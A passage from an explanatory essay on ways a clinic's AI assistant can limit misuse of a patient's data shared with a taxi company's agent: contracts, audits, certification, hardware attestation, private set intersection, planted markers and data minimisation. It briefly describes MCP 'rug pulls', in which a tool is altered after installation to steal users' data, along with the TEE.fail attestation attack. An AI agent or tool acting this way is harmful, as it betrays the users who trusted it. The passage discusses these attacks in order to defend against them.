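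The clinic's assistant can't compare taxi companies' privacy practices by reading their Agent Cards either. Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about*, a lawyer's critique from June 2025, says that the cards have no standard fields for how a company uses, shares or stores personal data, and that a company can put anything it likes on its card. An A2A extension could add the missing fields, but it could not ensure that companies fill them in truthfully.

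### Contracts, audits and a false certificate

A contract gives the taxi company a reason to comply, beyond the clauses that the law already requires. In a simple model, breaking the contract does not pay if

*g* < *p* × *L*,

where *g* is the gain from the breach, *p* is the chance of discovery and *L* is what the company would then lose. Selling 1,000 patients' addresses for €5 each would earn €5,000. If damages and lost business would cost the company €100,000, the sale is a bad bet whenever the chance of discovery is above 5%. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on the fifth.

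Audits raise *p*. An auditor can sample the company's logs, check that expired addresses are gone and compare the dispatcher's records with the clinic's. This takes days of specialist work, which is hard to justify for a few rides a week. An auditor also sees only the systems the company reveals, and may miss a copy kept somewhere else.

The best-known case of a company trusting a data recipient's word is Facebook's experience with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 complaint against the consultancy describes a personality quiz app that the researcher Aleksandr Kogan ran on Facebook. About 250,000 to 270,000 American users took part, and the app also collected data on at least 50 million of their friends. The app told users it would not collect identifying information, but it did.

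Facebook's rules already restricted what developers could do with such data. In a separate complaint against Facebook, the FTC alleged that the company did not screen developers before giving them access, but relied on their agreement to its terms and on penalties for violations it later learned about. The FTC also alleged that Facebook enforced those terms inconsistently, often based on how much money a developer brought in.

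In December 2015, the press reported the transfer to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook said it then demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica delete the data, and that both certified they had. In March 2018, journalists reported that copies still existed. Cambridge Analytica went bankrupt that year, so little of the company was left to punish when the FTC ruled against it in 2019. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for a wider set of privacy failures.

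The FTC kept using certificates in its 2019 order, which requires Facebook to obtain them from app developers every year and to cut off data for which a developer fails to provide one. But Facebook must also monitor developers with manual reviews, automated scans and regular audits or technical tests.

A taxi company has much less to gain from Ana's address than a political consultancy had from millions of profiles, but its deletion certificate would have the same weakness. The clinic would learn only that someone was willing to sign it.

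### Certification and registries

With certification, one body examines a taxi company and every clinic can rely on the result, so each clinic doesn't have to do its own check. A registry lists the certified agents, and the clinic's assistant can check the list during a booking.

However, software can change after the examination. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes "rug pulls", in which a developer changes an MCP tool to steal users' data after they have installed it. The paper compares MCP with npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python code. Both registries began as very open systems, but malicious packages forced them to add stronger signing and checks on publishers. If a certificate covers only one signed version of a tool, any changed version is uncertified until someone reviews it.

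Frequent changes make certification expensive. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security survey of MCP servers on the open internet, found in one part of the study that 193 of 464 servers were unreachable about three days after the researchers had confirmed them. An annual certificate would outlast many such services, though an established taxi company should be more stable.

A registry can also use reputation ratings, but these are easy to fake if one operator can register many agents that vouch for each other. Reid and colleagues cite research that traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents, to only about 17,000 human owners. To prevent such fake ratings, a registry for patient transport would have to tie every agent to a verified company. Even then, a certificate for the company's software would not cover an employee who exports the customer list.

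### Attestation in secure hardware

Remote attestation lets the clinic check which program will receive the data before sending anything. The taxi company runs its booking program in a protected part of a processor that its own administrators are not supposed to be able to read. The check works as follows:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
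2. The clinic's software verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of a version an independent reviewer has approved.
3. If they match, the clinic encrypts the address so that only the protected program can read it.

Apple uses a similar method for Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests on remote servers. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

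The reviewer could confirm that the taxi company's program deletes addresses on their expiry date and sends them only to approved dispatchers. The clinic would then have evidence for the third premise that does not depend on the company's word. But a hash only identifies a program, so someone has to review every update to check that it still keeps the limits. If the program includes a language model, the hash can identify the model but cannot show how it will respond to an unusual message.

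Attestation also can't control people. The driver has to see the address, and can write it down.

The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on protected areas in Intel and AMD server processors. Using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory, they extracted secret keys, including some used for attestation. An attacker with those keys could pass off an unprotected program as a protected one. The attack requires physical access, which a taxi company has if it owns the server. The clinic could insist on a server at a large cloud provider, but would then have to trust the provider.

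### Computing an answer without sharing the data

Sometimes the recipient needs only an answer. Silence Laboratories' *A2A Extension* specifies how agents can request three kinds of joint computation: finding the entries two lists have in common, looking up an entry without revealing which one, and calculating a result from inputs that stay private.

For example, a city might subsidise taxi rides for some disabled residents, and the clinic might want to know which of its patients are on the taxi company's list of eligible passengers. One standard method uses secret numbers, *a* for the clinic and *b* for the company. The clinic turns each patient number *x* into a scrambled value *H*(*x*)<sup>*a*</sup>, and the company raises that value to the power *b*. The company also sends *H*(*y*)<sup>*b*</sup> for every number *y* on its own list, and the clinic raises these to the power *a*. Since

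*H*(*x*)<sup>*ab*</sup> = *H*(*y*)<sup>*ba*</sup> when *x* = *y*,

the clinic can see which patients match. The company does not learn who the patients are, and the clinic learns nothing about other people on the company's list except how many there are.

The method assumes honest inputs. A clinic that entered every possible patient number could discover the whole list. In Silence Laboratories' extension, each agent declares what data it holds and commits to that declaration with a hash. The hash makes the declaration harder to change later but doesn't prove that the data is genuine. The request also has no field for what the recipient may do with the result.

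Joint computation suits fraud checks better than bookings. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Taxi companies could do something similar. But even with joint computation, someone has to learn Ana's address to send a car there.

### Planted markers

A marker is a value given to only one recipient, so that if it turns up elsewhere, it shows where the data came from. Companies that rent out mailing lists have long added invented names to the lists for this reason. The clinic could give the taxi company an email address for Ana that the clinic gives to no one else. If an advertisement for mobility aids arrives at that address, the advertiser probably got it from the taxi company or from someone the taxi company gave it to.

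Markers also work for samples. If a company misuses a random fraction *f* of its records and *m* of the records are markers, the chance of misusing at least one marker is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If the company misuses 5% of its records, there is a 64% chance that the misused records include at least one of 20 markers, and a 95% chance with 60 markers. The clinic still has to notice the misuse. An advertisement is easy to notice, but a company that trains a model on the data or builds a profile of Ana may leave no visible sign.

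Tracing can fail as well. If the taxi company forwards the same email address to the dispatcher, the marker can't show which of them leaked it. Each sender would need to create a new marker for the next recipient, which a dishonest sender won't do. A marker also can't show whether the data was sold or stolen. And booking rides for invented patients sends drivers on wasted trips.

### Sending less, or nothing

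The clinic can reduce its dependence on all five premises by sending less. For instance, it could give the taxi company a temporary phone number that forwards calls to Ana and stops working on 30 November. The dispatcher could keep the number but couldn't use it to reach her after that date. If the number is unique to the taxi company, it also works as a marker.

Few facts can be made to expire this way. Ana's street address, for example, remains usable after the clinic shares it. The clinic could avoid sending any data by running its own van, but that would cost far more per ride. It could also give Ana a taxi voucher and let her book the ride herself, but then she would have to do the work meant for the assistant, and the taxi company would still get her address.

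### Three settings

The clinic's options depend on what governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum set of rules the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as when a hospital has its own patient transport service. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common framework, such as the rules of a patient-transport marketplace. Open environments have no common authority. For example, the assistant might find an unfamiliar taxi company through a web search.

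| Means | One governing organisation | Agreed framework | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and audits | The organisation inspects its own systems | Terms of membership, joint tests and shared logs | Standard terms, with little chance of an audit |
| Certification or registry | An internal list of approved agents | The marketplace vets members and can suspend them | Voluntary schemes, mostly immature |
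| Attestation | Possible, but seldom needed | The marketplace can require it | Only if the recipient offers it |
| Joint computation | Seldom needed | Works if members adopt the same protocol | Rarely available |
| Markers | Can expose careless or dishonest staff | Members can pool what they find | Can reveal misuse, but the culprit may be out of reach |
| Sending less | Available | Available | Available, and often the only dependable choice |

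The agreed framework helps Ana the most. A marketplace could define the label's fields, reject messages without a label, and suspend a company that sends addresses to an unapproved dispatcher. Reid and colleagues also propose a shared log in which each member signs the record of its own agents' actions, so that members can compare their accounts of what happened.

Somebody has to build and pay for such a framework, and the software has to be compatible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes proposals for carrying limited authority through a chain of agents, but says they are at an early stage and depend on adoption by the companies that run tools.

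Open environments may become harder to police. Reid and colleagues report research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of MCP tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A human can still be responsible for such a tool, but may know little about what it does with a user's address.

A clinic can also fail to notice when its assistant starts dealing with an agent that the clinic doesn't govern. This could happen if the clinic has always booked rides by phone with a local company, and that company replaces its receptionist with an AI agent.

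### Making someone answer for a breach

It may be unreasonable to demand that the limits always hold. People use taxis and clinics even though a driver could gossip about a passenger or a receptionist could sell a list of patients. The law prohibits this conduct, punishes some of those responsible and compensates some of the victims. On this view, the clinic needs to know who received Ana's data and who will pay if something goes wrong, but it doesn't need proof that the limits will hold.

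This is a strong objection to demanding attestation for every taxi booking. It also fits the evidence on premises 1 to 3, since even good agents make mistakes and liability gives their operators a reason to reduce them. But someone can be held responsible only if the fifth premise holds. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, notes that the field has not yet defined what evidence an agent should produce to show that it complied with a policy. Without such evidence, Ana may be unable to prove which company failed her. Even if she can, the company that owes her money may be bankrupt.

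The other reply is that nobody can take data back after sending it. As Reid and colleagues point out, the sender then has to rely on cooperation, contracts or courts. Even if the taxi company had to pay a fine, a stranger would still know that Ana was treated for depression.

How much this matters depends on the data. Ana can change her phone number, and she will need a wheelchair for only six more weeks. Sharing such details with a known taxi company that has a contract and something to lose is a reasonable risk, even if its agent sometimes gets the label wrong. Her psychiatric history will be sensitive for the rest of her life, and if it were disclosed, compensation would repair little of the harm. The taxi company has no use for that history, so the clinic should leave it out of the booking however trustworthy the company seems.
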